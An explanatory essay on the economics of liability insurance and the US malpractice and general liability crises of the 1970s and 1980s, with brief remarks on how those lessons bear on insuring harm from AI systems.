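# Past liability insurance crises and whether AI risks can be insured

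## How liability insurance works and when it fails

Liability insurance pays a policyholder's legal costs when someone sues them for causing harm, and covers any resulting damages or settlement. Doctors buy it against malpractice suits, manufacturers against claims over defective products, and cities against claims by people who get hurt on their roads. Unlike fire insurance, which compensates the policyholder, liability insurance compensates the people the policyholder has harmed. The size of a loss therefore depends on court rulings and settlements, often reached years after the event.

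In the United States, liability insurance suddenly became expensive or unobtainable in three main crises: the medical malpractice crisis of the 1970s, the general liability crisis of 1984–86 and the medical malpractice crisis of 2001–04. Insurers now have to decide whether to cover harm from artificial intelligence, and at what price, for the companies that build AI models (developers) and the businesses that use them in products and services (deployers). The earlier crises are relevant to that decision because insurers would again be charging a fixed premium before they know how many claims will follow or how large they will be.

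### From premium to last payment

To price a year of malpractice cover for an obstetrician, an insurer first estimates how often obstetricians in that state face successful suits and how much those suits cost. It adds the expense of handling claims, a contribution to its financial cushion, and a profit if it has shareholders. Then it subtracts what it expects to earn by investing the premium before the claims fall due. This account follows *Medical Malpractice Insurance* (2003), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

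Premiums depend partly on the insurer's investment returns, so doctors may have to pay more for liability insurance even if they are no more careless than the year before. GAO gives the example of an insurer with $100,000 invested and $25,000 a year in premiums. If the return on its investments drops by one percentage point, it loses $1,000 of income and must raise premiums by 4 per cent to make that up.

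When a patient sues, the insurer records a loss made up of what it has already paid on the claim and what it still expects to pay. The unpaid part, added up over all claims under policies already sold, is the loss reserve. It appears in the accounts as a liability, but it is an estimate, and malpractice claims are hard to estimate. GAO found that they took more than five years on average to resolve and sometimes eight to ten, that similar claims could end in very different payments, and that the relevant pool (one specialty in one state, say) was often small. If a reserve proves too low, the insurer has to raise it, and the increase counts as a loss in the year of the correction. The insurer releases any excess reserve as income, so an overestimate made several years earlier can raise current profits and hold premiums down while the underlying claims are rising.

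An insurer needs more assets than liabilities because its reserves can turn out to be too low. The difference between assets and liabilities is its surplus. State regulators watch the ratio of premiums to surplus, and malpractice insurers generally try to keep the two about equal, so an insurer's surplus limits how much cover it can sell. A mutual, which its policyholders own, can increase its surplus only slowly, through profits or further contributions from members. An insurer with shareholders can try to raise new money, but investors are hard to persuade when profits are falling.

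A large unexpected loss therefore reduces the supply of cover just when insurers want higher prices. This is one leading explanation of the underwriting cycle, the recurring swing between soft markets, when cover is cheap and plentiful, and hard markets, when it is expensive and scarce. Winter (1991), in *The Liability Insurance Market*, called the cycle the dominant feature of the American market over the preceding few decades and said it had become increasingly concentrated in liability lines since the 1960s.

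Insurers can also pass risk on by buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. *Insurability Conditions and the Supply of Coverage* (Kunreuther 1998) describes a typical contract for natural disasters. The insurer pays the first $50 million of losses from one event, the reinsurer pays the next $50 million, and the insurer pays anything above $100 million. Liability insurers buy the same kind of protection against very large claims, and the smaller malpractice insurers depend on it heavily. The obstetrician's premium therefore also covers the cost of reinsurance.

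An insurer does not learn whether the premiums for a policy year were enough until the last claim from that year closes. By then it has sold perhaps ten more years of policies based on its estimates.

### One injury, claimed nine years later

Suppose the obstetrician injures a baby during a delivery in March 2010, and the parents sue in March 2019. Who pays depends on the type of policy.

An occurrence policy covers harm that happens during the policy year, no matter when the claim is made. If an obstetrician faces a claim in 2019 over harm that happened in 2010, the insurer that sold the 2010 policy pays, even if the obstetrician has changed insurers twice since. That insurer set its premium based on what it expected in 2010, but the amount it pays depends on medical prices in 2019 and on how courts apply the law that year.

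A claims-made policy covers claims that reach the insurer during the policy year, provided the harm happened on or after a "retroactive date" written into the contract. In the obstetrician's case, the 2019 insurer pays if its retroactive date is March 2010 or earlier. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Types of Medical Malpractice Insurance Policies* (2008) uses a similar dated example to show that policies differ in what counts as a claim. Some accept notice of a possible claim. If the obstetrician had reported the difficult birth in 2012 under such a policy, the 2012 insurer would pay for the 2019 lawsuit. Other policies count only a demand for money from the injured party, so a doctor who moves between insurers with different definitions can find that neither covers the claim.

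A doctor who stops buying claims-made cover also has a gap. If the obstetrician retired in 2015, no policy would be in force when the parents sued. "Tail" cover fills this gap by extending the period for reporting claims under the last policy. Insurers typically provide it free if the doctor dies, becomes disabled or has a qualifying retirement, and otherwise charge for it. A doctor who switches insurers may be able to buy "prior acts" cover from the new one instead.

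Claims-made policies are easier to price because the insurer has fewer years to forecast and can adjust the premium each year as claims come in. A first-year policy is cheap because it covers almost no past incidents. The premium then rises for five to eight years until it approaches the price of an occurrence policy. But this arrangement shifts uncertainty to the doctor, who now carries the risk that an old injury will surface after renewal has become expensive or the insurer has left the state.

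Insurers pay claims faster in some lines of business than in others. The US Internal Revenue Service estimates payment patterns for each line in *Rev. Proc. 2016-58* (2016), because insurers must discount unpaid losses when they calculate their taxable income.

| Share of one year's losses paid by the end of | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical damage to cars | 90.3% | about 100% | about 100% |
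| Private car liability | 43.0% | 96.3% | 99.6% |
| Malpractice, claims-made | 6.3% | 71.3% | 97.5% |
| Malpractice, occurrence | 1.2% | 42.4% | 91.7% |
| Products liability, occurrence | 7.2% | 54.4% | 83.9% |
| Other liability, occurrence | 10.1% | 64.3% | 86.9% |

Insurers call lines that pay claims slowly "long-tail" business. An insurer of car bodywork knows within about a year whether it charged enough. An insurer selling occurrence cover to doctors has paid less than half its losses after five years, and investment income helps cover the rest. The IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2023-10* (2023) valued each dollar of unpaid occurrence malpractice losses at about 88 cents at the end of the first year, using an interest rate of 2.67 per cent. The other 12 cents is interest the insurer can expect to earn before it pays the claims.

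### Why correlated losses are different

Insurance works because average losses are more predictable than individual ones. It is hard to predict whether one driver will crash this year, but the share of 100,000 drivers who crash changes little from year to year, provided that one crash does not make another more likely. Correlated losses tend to hit many policyholders at once, which makes the average less predictable.

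Let an insurer sell *n* policies. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the loss on a single policy (the usual measure of how far results stray from the average), and let *r* be the correlation between the losses on any two policies. The variance of the insurer's total losses, which is the square of their standard deviation, is

variance = n × s² × (1 + (n − 1) × r)

An insurer that sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million loss, expects $100 million in losses whether or not the losses are correlated. The standard deviation of the loss on a single policy is about $99,500. If losses are independent, the standard deviation of the total is about $10 million. A correlation of 0.05 between the losses on any two policies makes the variance of the total about 501 times as large and raises its standard deviation to about $223 million.

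A correlation of 0.05 is too small to notice in the records of two policyholders, but it matters here because each policy is correlated with 9,999 others. For example, the correlation is almost exactly 0.05 if nobody claims in five years out of six and 6 per cent of policyholders claim in the other year. Claims still average 1 per cent a year, but the bad year costs $600 million.

An insurer that charges $100 million in premiums and follows the malpractice rule of thumb holds about $100 million of surplus. If losses are independent, that surplus equals ten standard deviations of losses, far more than the insurer is ever likely to need. With the correlated pattern, the insurer is $400 million short in the first bad year. Doubling the business to 20,000 policies reduces the standard deviation of independent losses from 10 to 7 per cent of expected losses, but the standard deviation of correlated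 losses stays at about 223 per cent.

Holding surplus is expensive, so insurers charge more to cover correlated risks. Shavell (2014) illustrates the extreme case in *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*. An insurer that provides $1 billion of theft cover across 40,000 cars, each with an independent 1 per cent risk of being stolen, can almost certainly meet its claims with $12 million. At a financing cost of 4 per cent a year, holding that sum costs $480,000 annually. If the same $1 billion of cover is for an event with a 1 per cent chance of hitting every policyholder at once, the insurer needs the whole $1 billion, which costs $40 million a year to hold. Premiums must also cover expected losses of $10 million, so they come to $50 million, or five times expected losses.

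Most correlation is milder than that. In the example with 10,000 policies, the insurer needs a surplus of $500 million to survive the bad year. At 4 per cent, that surplus costs $20 million, on top of $100 million in expected losses. Buyers might well accept a premium one-fifth higher. It would be harder to find investors willing to put up $500 million that they stand to lose one year in six.

Losses can also behave as if they were correlated when the insurer does not know the odds. Shavell imagines many separate policies, each with $100 at stake, where the chance of loss is either 25 per cent for all of them or 75 per cent for all of them, with equal probability. The average chance is 50 per cent, but an insurer that charges $50 has an even chance of ruin. It must charge slightly more than $75 to be safe. Liability insurers face this problem because of doctrinal uncertainty, meaning doubt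 about which harms courts will hold policyholders liable for or which losses they will say a policy covers. A single ruling can raise the odds of loss for every policy in force. Danzon (1984), in *Tort Reform and the Role of Government in Private Insurance Markets*, called this "sociolegal risk" and pointed out that it does not depend on the size of the pool. She also argued that insurers cannot spread it without cost across other lines of business or through the stock market.

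Shavell gives reasons to think that insurers can bear much of the risk that liability rules will change. Ordinary liability policies already protect buyers against changes made while the policy runs, and insurers can sell that protection because a new rule produces claims only from the minority who go on to cause harm. Changes in the law are also mostly unrelated to hurricanes or recessions, so the risk should appeal to reinsurers that want to diversify. He concedes that, by the same reasoning, earthquake and flood cover should be plentiful, and it is not. Claims from a minority can also be enough to cause serious losses, as in the bad year above, when only 6 per cent of policyholders made a claim.

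### Adverse selection and moral hazard

The buyers of insurance can cause trouble too, in two ways that economists keep apart.

Adverse selection is the tendency of riskier buyers to stay in an insurance pool while safer ones leave. In Kunreuther's example, half the population has a 10 per cent chance of losing $100 and the other half has a 30 per cent chance. An insurer that cannot tell them apart charges everyone the average expected loss, $20. The safer people, who expect to lose only $10, mostly decline. The riskier people buy, and the insurer loses an average of $10 per policy. Raising the price to $30 stops the losses but makes the policy even less attractive to the safer half. Adverse selection requires buyers to know more about their own risk than the insurer does. If both are equally ignorant, they can trade at the average price.

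Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. Suppose a person's chance of losing $100 is 10 per cent without insurance and rises to 30 per cent with it, because the person stops taking precautions. If the insurer charges $10, based on the records of uninsured people, it loses an average of $20 per policy. An insurer that expects the change in behaviour can charge $30 and break even, but the extra accidents still happen, and with liability cover they hurt other people. Insurers try to limit moral hazard by leaving part of the loss with the policyholder, through a deductible or a cap on cover, or by requiring precautions before they sell a policy.

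### What makes a risk insurable

The standard checklist for insurability comes from a 1982 work by Berliner. *Insurability in Microinsurance Markets* (Biener and Eling, 2012) sets it out as nine criteria in three groups. The actuarial criteria are that losses are random, independent and predictable, that the largest possible loss is manageable, that the average loss per event is moderate, that the pool is large enough, and that adverse selection and moral hazard are not excessive. The large pool is Biener and Eling's amendment to Berliner's criterion, which called for frequent losses. The market criteria are that buyers can afford a premium that covers the insurer's costs and that the limits on cover are acceptable. The societal criteria are that the cover is consistent with public policy and that the law allows it.

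Few risks pass every test of insurability. When a risk fails one, insurers usually raise the price or narrow the cover before they stop selling it. According to Biener and Eling, an adequate premium includes expected losses, expenses, a margin for bad luck and a further margin for the chance that the insurer has misjudged the odds. That last margin can be large. A survey reported by Kunreuther asked underwriters to price earthquake cover for a factory. When experts disagreed about both the probability and the size of the loss, the underwriters charged 1.43 to 1.77 times what they charged for a well-understood risk with similar stakes. Each ratio rests on 6 to 23 answers, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its exact size.

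If the margins grow large enough, the market disappears even if no one has declared the risk uninsurable. American insurers sold flood cover in the late 1890s and again in the mid-1920s, and withdrew after heavy losses. By 1952 the industry held that the public would not buy cover at rates high enough to pay the annual losses, and in 1968 Congress set up a federal flood programme. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) see the lack of independence between losses as the most novel difficulty in insuring AI, since many businesses rely on the same few underlying models.

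Insurers can cover a risk that they cannot price accurately, and neither cover nor accurate pricing guarantees that anyone will be more careful. Insurers have covered things for which no claims record could exist, such as the legs of the film star Betty Grable, an example Shavell notes. They agreed on a price, but nobody could have shown that it was the right one.

Premiums can be accurate on average without encouraging policyholders to take more care. Malpractice insurers set their basic rates by specialty and region. An insurer can correctly predict the average cost of claims against a region's surgeons and break even every year, but a careless surgeon who improves won't pay a lower premium. To reward the improvement, the insurer would have to observe care directly or base each policyholder's premium on their own claims record, which is called experience rating.

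In the nineteenth century, the mutual companies that insured New England's textile mills against fire inspected each mill before selling a policy and again while it was in force, and they cancelled the policies of mills that were poor risks. After an inspection in 1865, the president of one insurer, Boston Manufacturers, offered a mill its old rate if it installed another pump and a higher rate if it did not. Another, Spinners Mutual, insured only mills with automatic sprinklers. Kunreuther, who recounts these cases, treats them as the best example of insurance that reduces risk as well as spreading it. A rule like Spinners Mutual's works only if inspectors can see whether a mill has sprinklers and the insurer is right that sprinklers prevent large fires.

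## The medical malpractice crisis of the 1970s

Even before the crisis, American doctors had few insurers to choose from. Writing some years earlier in *Medical Malpractice – The Insurance Scene*, Urthoff counted two important insurers left in California and one that covered most of New York's doctors. Malpractice cover was a sideline for insurers. According to Robinson (1986), in *The Medical Malpractice Crisis of the 1970's*, it brought in less than 0.5 per cent of all property and liability premiums before 1970, so a large insurer could drop it at little cost. Insurers also commonly covered a local medical society as a group, so one company's departure could send thousands of doctors looking for insurance at the same time.

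### The withdrawals of 1974–76

Argonaut, which insured New York's doctors, raised its rates there by 93.5 per cent in 1974 and requested a further 196.8 per cent increase in 1975, according to Gusmano's *Medical Malpractice*. Together, the two increases would have raised premiums to nearly six times their earlier level. After protests, Argonaut apparently dropped the second increase and instead stopped selling malpractice cover when its New York policies expired on 1 July 1975.

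A 50-state survey by the magazine *Medical World News*, preserved in a committee file of the Alaska State Legislature (1976), describes the insurers' withdrawal as of January 1976. St. Paul, another large insurer, had left Maryland and 16 other states within a year. Argonaut had left, or tried to leave, every state where it was the main insurer, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, though it was thinking of staying in Hawaii, where it made a profit. Lloyd's of London had stopped selling malpractice cover, and Signal Imperial of Los Angeles was insolvent. Only about five big companies were still writing new policies in more than one state.

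The survey also listed premiums for high-risk specialists such as orthopaedic surgeons. The amount of cover sometimes differed between the two years, so the changes in premiums are approximate.

| State | January 1975 | January 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| New York | $14,329 | $17,155 |
| Rhode Island | $1,209 | $5,838 |
| Tennessee | $3,128 | $12,509 |
| New Hampshire | $486 | $1,693 |
| South Dakota | $6,428 | $2,087 |

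South Dakota's premium probably fell because St. Paul, the insurer listed there, had moved to claims-made policies, which cost little in their first year.

About 30 per cent of Alaska's 270 physicians had no malpractice insurance, including 13 of the 16 in Juneau. *On the Cusp of the Next Medical Malpractice Insurance Crisis* (Peters, 2022) describes how physicians in California went on strike for four weeks and public hospitals overflowed with patients. Doctors in southern California threatened another slowdown over the premiums due in January 1976, when Travelers planned to charge orthopaedists and neurosurgeons $36,239. A hospital official said that "only a few guys" in about ten of the region's 230 hospitals had taken any action so far, but observers expected more to join once the new rates took effect.

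Premiums had already been rising for years. Between 1960 and 1972 they rose by about 600 per cent for doctors in the second-lowest risk class and 900 per cent for those in the second-highest. They were still modest relative to doctors' earnings. In 1970 they were 1.8 per cent of income in the lower of those classes and 4.2 per cent in the higher. Robinson, who reports these figures, also notes that some state regulators refused large increases, often because the medical societies had asked them to. These refusals gave insurers a further reason to leave the market.

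### Claims, law or investments?

Doctors and insurers blamed rising premiums on high awards. Lawyers for injured patients replied that verdicts were rising much more slowly than premiums, and that insurers were charging more to recover their stock market losses.

The growth in claims is the best documented of these causes. Industry data for the late 1960s and early 1970s show the number of claims per 100 doctors rising by more than 12 per cent a year and the average cost of a claim by more than 10 per cent. Together, these increases raise the cost of claims per doctor by about 23 per cent a year. Premiums grew by roughly 18 to 21 per cent a year from 1960 to 1972, so growth in claims near that rate could account for the rise in premiums. A committee of the New York City bar concluded in April 1975 that both the number of claims and the average payment had risen substantially, but a statement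 included in its report disagreed, calling the number of suits low and relatively stable.

The reasons patients sued more often are harder to establish. Robinson finds no reliable evidence that doctors had become more careless, and claims were rising fastest in big cities, where standards were probably highest. However, many injuries caused by negligence never led to a claim. One study of two hospitals found 517 such injuries and only 31 claims. Claims could therefore multiply without any change in the quality of care if patients became slightly more willing to sue or lawyers slightly more willing to take their cases. Surgery also became more common, rising from 61 operations per 1,000 people in 1949 to 95 in 1975. Fewer than half the states adopted no-fault car insurance, and California, a leading source of malpractice claims, never did, which weakens the popular theory that no-fault had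 driven accident lawyers into malpractice work.

Many doctors blamed the courts, which from about 1960 had relaxed several rules that protected doctors. Under the "locality rule", a patient had to prove that a doctor fell short of the customs of the local profession, which often meant finding a local colleague willing to testify. Courts widened the pool of experts who could testify. They also abolished the immunity of charitable hospitals, and let the deadline for suing run from when a hidden injury was discovered instead of from the treatment.

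The evidence that these changes caused the surge is weak. Many happened gradually, whereas claims rose suddenly. The best-known rulings on informed consent, which asked what a reasonable patient would want to know before agreeing to treatment, date mostly from the 1970s, too late to have caused the earlier growth in claims. A study of appeal decisions found that some of the most controversial doctrines had mattered more to patients' success in 1950–60 than in 1961–71. Robinson is still certain that the law made an important contribution, because patients and lawyers would not have brought so many more suits unless suing had become cheaper or more rewarding. The inference is reasonable, but he calls it intuitive and says that no empirical study had adequately tested it.

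Later experience abroad gives some reason for doubt. Danzon (1990), in *The "Crisis" in Medical Malpractice*, found that claims and insurance costs had risen as sharply in Canada and the United Kingdom as in the United States, although the law in both countries was generally less favourable to patients. Costs in both countries remained lower in absolute terms, so the law may well affect how much a country pays for malpractice, while something the three countries had in common pushed the cost up.

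Insurers stressed a different difficulty, the long tail of occurrence policies. Robinson accepts that the long tail made forecasting harder but points out that it does little harm if claims grow at a steady rate, since an insurer can build the growth into its price. It becomes a problem when the rate changes. If an insurer expected costs to grow by 10 per cent a year and they grew by 23 per cent, it would owe about three-quarters more than planned on claims it settled five years later.

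Some of that error was avoidable, because the growth in claims was already known, but insurers had paid little attention to such a small line of business. In 1961, Somers and Anne Somers had written of a "vast increase in malpractice claims and suits", as Somers recalled in *The Malpractice Controversy and the Quality of Patient Care*. When insurers did react, they projected the recent trend forward and asked for higher premiums than the latest claims seemed to justify.

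The tail can also be overstated, since in a 1974 industry study patients had reported over 98 per cent of claims within five years of the injury. But insurers pay many claims long after patients report them, so old policies could be very costly. *Trends in Medical Malpractice Insurance, 1970-1985*, by the insurance broker Posner (1986), reports that Employers of Wausau gave up malpractice insurance in the 1970s and then, between 1982 and 1984, added $200 million to its loss reserves for policies it had sold before leaving.

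Insurers also lost money on investments when share prices fell in the early 1970s, which cut their surplus just as claims were rising. In New York, critics attributed Argonaut's troubles to its management and investment decisions, including the sale of part of its share portfolio at a loss of $18 million. Investment losses cannot explain why premiums had been rising since 1960, but they fit the timing of the crisis better, because an insurer short of surplus has to cut back somewhere, and malpractice was a small and unpredictable line. Neither Robinson nor Posner estimates how much of insurers' retreat from malpractice was due to investments and how much to claims.

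### Claims-made policies

St. Paul led the switch from occurrence to claims-made policies, which let insurers reprice each year instead of forecasting a decade ahead. Insurers still bore the risk that a patient would be injured and claim that year, but doctors now bore the risk that changes in legal doctrine and long-run medical inflation would raise their premiums at renewal.

Doctors resisted, mainly because they would have to buy tail cover when they retired. Some early contracts, including the only new policies on offer in Alaska, did not even guarantee that they could buy it. Regulators were also wary. By January 1976 St. Paul was selling malpractice cover only in the 33 states that allowed the new form, and it left Indiana after the state's insurance commissioner refused permission.

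Many insurers then sold only claims-made policies. Robinson says most insurers switched in the 1970s, but Posner estimates that claims-made policies brought in less than a third of malpractice premiums until 1984, when changes in the reinsurance market pushed the share towards half. GAO found that the vast majority of policies were claims-made by 2003.

### Insurers owned by doctors

Doctors set up their own insurers where commercial ones had left. State medical societies and other physicians' groups sponsored nearly 40 new insurers between 1975 and 1982. The doctors' plan in New York had 15,000 members by January 1976, six months after Argonaut's exit.

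These companies faced the same patients and courts as the insurers that had just left the market, but they had several advantages, one of which was being new. A commercial insurer in 1976 was still paying for injuries from years before, under its old occurrence policies. A new company that covered only future incidents had few claims to pay for its first several years. GAO explains that its members could pay about what a commercial insurer would have charged, and much of the money could go into surplus. This advantage shrank as claims arrived.

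Doctor-owned insurers' advantage in information may have lasted longer. Doctors who run an insurer know which local colleagues and hospitals are risky and how the local courts behave. This knowledge reduces adverse selection, because applicants can hide less, and it lowers the extra margin the insurer must charge for uncertainty about the risks.

Sharing risk among owners also helps with uncertainty that more information can't remove. A commercial insurer that misjudges the next decade of court rulings loses its shareholders' money, so it demands a high price to take that risk. A mutual's policyholders own any surplus, so they can get excess premiums back as dividends or lower rates, though they may have to put in more money if premiums turn out too low. Doctors can therefore pool a risk whose odds nobody knows without first persuading an outside investor that the price is right. They still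 bear the risk, and a ruling that affects every doctor in the state affects all of the company's owners at once.

*"Crises" in Medical Malpractice Insurance* (Harrington, Danzon and Epstein, 2008) presents the advantages of physician-owned companies in information and risk-sharing as theory, and much of the practical evidence comes from what insurers told GAO. The companies did last, however. Reinsurance also helped them at the start, because it was easy to buy in the mid-1970s. A typical company kept the first $200,000 to $500,000 of each loss and passed the rest on to reinsurers.

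The weakness of physician-owned insurers was that they were tempted to undercharge, because the people who set the premiums answered to the policyholders who paid them. Florida's physician-owned insurer went into receivership in 1984 and recovered only after new managers took over and policyholders contributed more surplus. By the mid-1980s, physician- and hospital-sponsored companies collected over half of malpractice premiums, and by 2003, insurers that physicians owned or ran covered about 60 per cent of the market.

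Hospitals also took on more of their own risk. By mid-1980 an estimated 750 to 1,000 of them had put money aside in self-insurance funds, and others had formed captives, which are insurers owned by the hospitals they cover. New Medicare reimbursement rules in 1977 made this much easier.

### Pools created by the states

A joint underwriting association requires a state's insurers to share malpractice business that none of them wants to take on alone. Companies that sell liability insurance in the state must join, and in many states property insurers must too. The association sets a premium and must cover any doctor or hospital that pays it. If premiums fall short, it bills the member companies in proportion to their size, so a car insurer could end up paying for claims against surgeons.

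Forty-three states authorised such associations, most of them as a last resort. In early 1976 an association was the only source of cover in Nevada, Rhode Island, South Carolina and Tennessee. Doctors in Rhode Island thought their association's rates exorbitant, partly because it added about 25 per cent in the first year to build a reserve. Posner reports that some associations elsewhere instead kept premiums below the expected cost of claims, which drove out commercial insurers that could not match them. The associations also made it easier for insurers to leave a state. St. Paul apparently withdrew from South Carolina and Massachusetts knowing that doctors there could still get cover. By mid-1985 only 13 associations were active.

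At least eleven states set up patient compensation funds, which pay the part of an award above a fixed amount. Suppose a doctor pays an insurer $10,000 to cover the first $100,000 of any claim, and pays the fund a surcharge of 20 per cent of that premium, or $2,000. If a patient wins $600,000, the insurer pays $100,000 and the fund pays $500,000. Some funds can bill every participating doctor and hospital again if they run short, so the participants in effect insure one another.

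Like the commercial insurers before them, most public funds charged too little for claims that were years away. They collected roughly what they needed to pay that year's awards and saved little. Early surcharges were only 10 to 20 per cent of the underlying premium, and in some years they stayed at zero because doctors objected to the funds visibly accumulating money. By the early 1980s some surcharges exceeded 100 per cent. Florida's fund, which had begun by offering unlimited cover above $100,000, collapsed and went to court with its own members over more than $100 million in disputed bills.

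### California's damage cap

At least half the states also passed major laws to restrict malpractice suits. The best known is California's Medical Injury Compensation Reform Act of 1975, or MICRA. It capped damages for pain, suffering and other non-economic harm at $250,000 but did not cap damages for medical costs and lost earnings. If a jury awarded $600,000 for care and lost earnings and $900,000 for pain and suffering, the patient would receive $850,000. Insurers told GAO that economic losses are easier to predict than non-economic ones, so a cap should make claims more predictable as well as smaller.

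California also limited lawyers' share of an award, on a scale that fell from 40 per cent of the first $50,000 to 10 per cent of anything above $200,000. Patients generally had to sue within three years of the injury or one year of discovering it, whichever came first. Either side could ask for future damages to be paid in instalments.

Leo McCarthy, the speaker of the state assembly, complained that insurers had refused to promise how much premiums would fall if the reforms they wanted became law. Within months of the law's adoption, Travelers was planning its premium increase of several hundred per cent. Courts in other states struck down some of the new caps, including one in Illinois. Robinson found that many other reforms changed less than they appeared to, because legislatures had often written the courts' existing rules into statute.

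The market recovered anyway. From 1978 to 1983, malpractice premiums in most states rose moderately, stayed flat or fell, and in the early 1980s the price of cover above $1 million per injury often dropped by half or more. In 1984 prices jumped again, and this time chemical companies, drug makers and company directors also had trouble finding liability insurance.

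## The general liability crisis of 1984–86: capital, interest rates and underpricing

General liability insurance covers businesses and public bodies against claims by members of the public, including people hurt by a company's products. Premiums barely grew in the early 1980s. *Price, Financial Quality, and Capital Flows in Insurance Markets* (Cummins and Danzon, 1997) reports that they then rose by more than 70 per cent a year in 1985 and 1986, so the industry's total nearly tripled in two years. Insurers also reduced the coverage they sold by raising deductibles, lowering limits and adding exclusions.

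### Who lost cover

In July 1985 the Southern California Rapid Transit District came within nine hours of taking its 2,500 buses off the road for lack of insurance. Its annual premium had risen from $67,000 to $3.2 million. In Blue Island, a Chicago suburb of 22,000 people, the city's premiums rose from $175,000 to $435,000 in one year, and residents met to argue about a 30 per cent tax increase. Time magazine reported both cases, and also reported that the insurance bill of a company selling beer at Detroit's baseball stadium went from $50,000 in 1983 to $1 million.

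Day-care centres had trouble getting insurance from early 1985, after reports of child abuse at some of them. That May, Bridgman's *Day-Care Centers Rocked By Rising Insurance Costs* (1985) reported that insurers were tripling and quadrupling premiums at renewal and cancelling some policies. In August, 24 family day-care centres in Rhode Island closed because they could not find affordable cover, according to Education Week's *Day Care* (1985). Mission Insurance Group, the main insurer of day-care centres, left the business. A good safety record was little help. In Time's *Sorry, Your Policy Is Canceled*, an official of the Georgia Day Care Association says insurers told centres, "We don't care what your record is."

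Nurse-midwives lost their group malpractice policy in July 1985, when the insurer did not renew it. A year later, ten companies agreed to share the risk of insuring 2,500 of them, the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) reported. Abraham's *Making Sense of the Liability Insurance Crisis* reports that in some states during 1986, company directors, nurse-midwives, day-care centres, bars, restaurants and some obstetricians could not buy cover at any price for months at a time.

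The crisis was milder for the typical buyer. GAO's *Liability Insurance* (1988) surveyed members of two associations, one of large organisations and one of small businesses, and found that most had kept their cover throughout 1985 and 1986. Large organisations paid a median of 54 per cent more for primary general liability cover, which pays the first layer of a claim. Their median increase for excess cover, which pays the part of a claim above the primary limit, was 214 per cent. Small businesses paid a median of 14 per cent more for primary cover, though only 57 of them answered. Insurance cost the large organisations only 0.6 per cent of their receipts in 1986, up from 0.3 per cent in 1985.

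Pollution cover was the main exception, as nearly three-quarters of the large organisations said they needed a primary policy for environmental liability and could not buy one. More than 23 per cent of respondents to one of GAO's questionnaires reported that an insurer had cancelled or declined to renew their directors' and officers' cover. GAO warned that a broad sample would miss small groups in serious difficulty, so its results are compatible with the stories about midwives and day-care centres.

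Insurers meanwhile rewrote the standard general liability policy. They introduced a claims-made version, put an overall dollar limit on cover and widened the pollution exclusion, according to GAO's *Changes in Policies Set Limits on Risks to Insurers*. Commercial buyers resisted the claims-made form much as doctors had a decade earlier.

The worst of the crisis was over by early 1987. In March, the Tort Policy Working Group, a group of senior federal officials, reported in *An Update on the Liability Crisis* (1987) that cover had become much easier to find, although premiums had settled at a far higher level. Claims had been growing for years before the crisis, so any explanation of it has to account for the sudden jump in premiums.

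### Falling interest rates

Suppose an insurer expects to pay $100 of claims in seven years' time. If it can earn 12 per cent a year, it needs $45 today, which will grow to $100. If it can earn only 7 per cent, it needs $62, so the cost of covering the same claims is 38 per cent higher. If the insurer also raises its estimate of the claims to $130, it needs $81, which is 79 per cent more than the original $45.

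The effect is greater for insurance with a longer tail, meaning a longer delay before claims are paid. For claims due in one year, the same fall in interest rates raises the cost by less than 5 per cent. Falling rates should therefore raise the price of products liability cover far more than the price of fire insurance, and prices did rise most sharply in general liability.

Interest rates also help explain the timing of the crisis. Between about 1978 and 1983, insurers could pay out more in claims and expenses than they collected in premiums and still make a profit, because their investments earned so much. *The Dimensions of the Product Liability Crisis* finds that rising interest rates in the early 1980s muted the effect of a steep increase in product liability litigation. When interest rates fell, premiums had to catch up with several years' growth in claims.

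Abraham argues that this explanation is limited because interest rates tend to move with inflation, and so do damages. Suppose that when the insurer's return drops from 12 to 7 per cent, its forecast of claims inflation drops from 8 to 3 per cent. The $100 of claims shrinks to about $72, and the insurer still needs about $45 to cover it. The amount it needs changes only if the gap between interest rates and inflation changes.

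That gap did widen for a while. After 1983 interest rates fell more slowly than inflation because investors feared that inflation would return. Abraham estimates that this had been earning insurers an extra 3 to 5 per cent a year. In a long-tail line, where the average claim is paid six to eight years after the policy is sold, losing that extra return would raise premiums by at most about 50 per cent (5 per cent compounded over eight years is 48 per cent). The median increase for excess cover was more than four times as large. Lower investment returns also do not explain why some insurers refused to sell cover at all, because an insurer can make up for them by charging more.

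Cummins and Danzon give interest rates a larger role, along with higher forecasts of claims. For each year, they subtracted selling costs and dividends to policyholders from general liability premiums, then divided the result by the present value of the claims that insurers expected from that year's accidents. This ratio, which measures how much insurers charged for each dollar of expected claims, fell sharply in 1982–84. It recovered in 1985–86, when it was only slightly higher than in the more normal years at the beginning and end of the decade. On this evidence, most of the rise in premiums reflected higher expected claims, lower interest rates and the end of a period of unusually low prices.

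The ratio relies on the insurers' own forecasts, which is a weakness. Actual payments rose steadily in the mid-1980s, while reserves for future payments lagged at first and then rose sharply in 1984–86. If insurers had panicked and overestimated future claims, excessive prices would have looked normal by this measure. But payments caught up with the forecasts in the data for 1987 and 1988, so the insurers do not seem to have exaggerated much.

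### A shortage of surplus

The economists Ralph Winter and Anne Gron attribute hard markets to a shortage of surplus in their capacity-constraint model. Cummins and Danzon set out the model in detail.

Suppose an insurer has $350 million of assets and expects to pay $250 million on policies it has already sold, so its surplus is $100 million. It sells $100 million of cover a year, which is as much as regulators and cautious customers will accept from a company with that surplus. Then claims under the old policies cost 20 per cent more than expected. The insurer raises its reserves from $250 million to $300 million, and its surplus halves to $50 million. It cannot charge its former customers more to make up the loss, and at the old prices it can now sell only $50 million of cover a year.

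If only one insurer lost half its surplus, half its customers would go to a competitor and prices would hardly move. In the early 1980s, however, asbestos and toxic waste were raising the cost of old policies throughout the industry. When every insurer has lost half its surplus, customers who want $100 million of cover have to compete for $50 million. They bid up the price until enough of them drop out or settle for less. Prices rise even if insurers expect no more claims next year than last year. They also rise for buyers with no past claims, because the same surplus supports every policy the insurer sells.

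Regulation can make the shortage worse, because higher prices raise the ratio of premiums to surplus that regulators watch. If the price rises by half, the insurer may still collect only $50 million of premiums, which now buys as much cover as $33 million did before. *Insurance Price Volatility and Underwriting Cycles*, a review of this research, credits Winter with the point.

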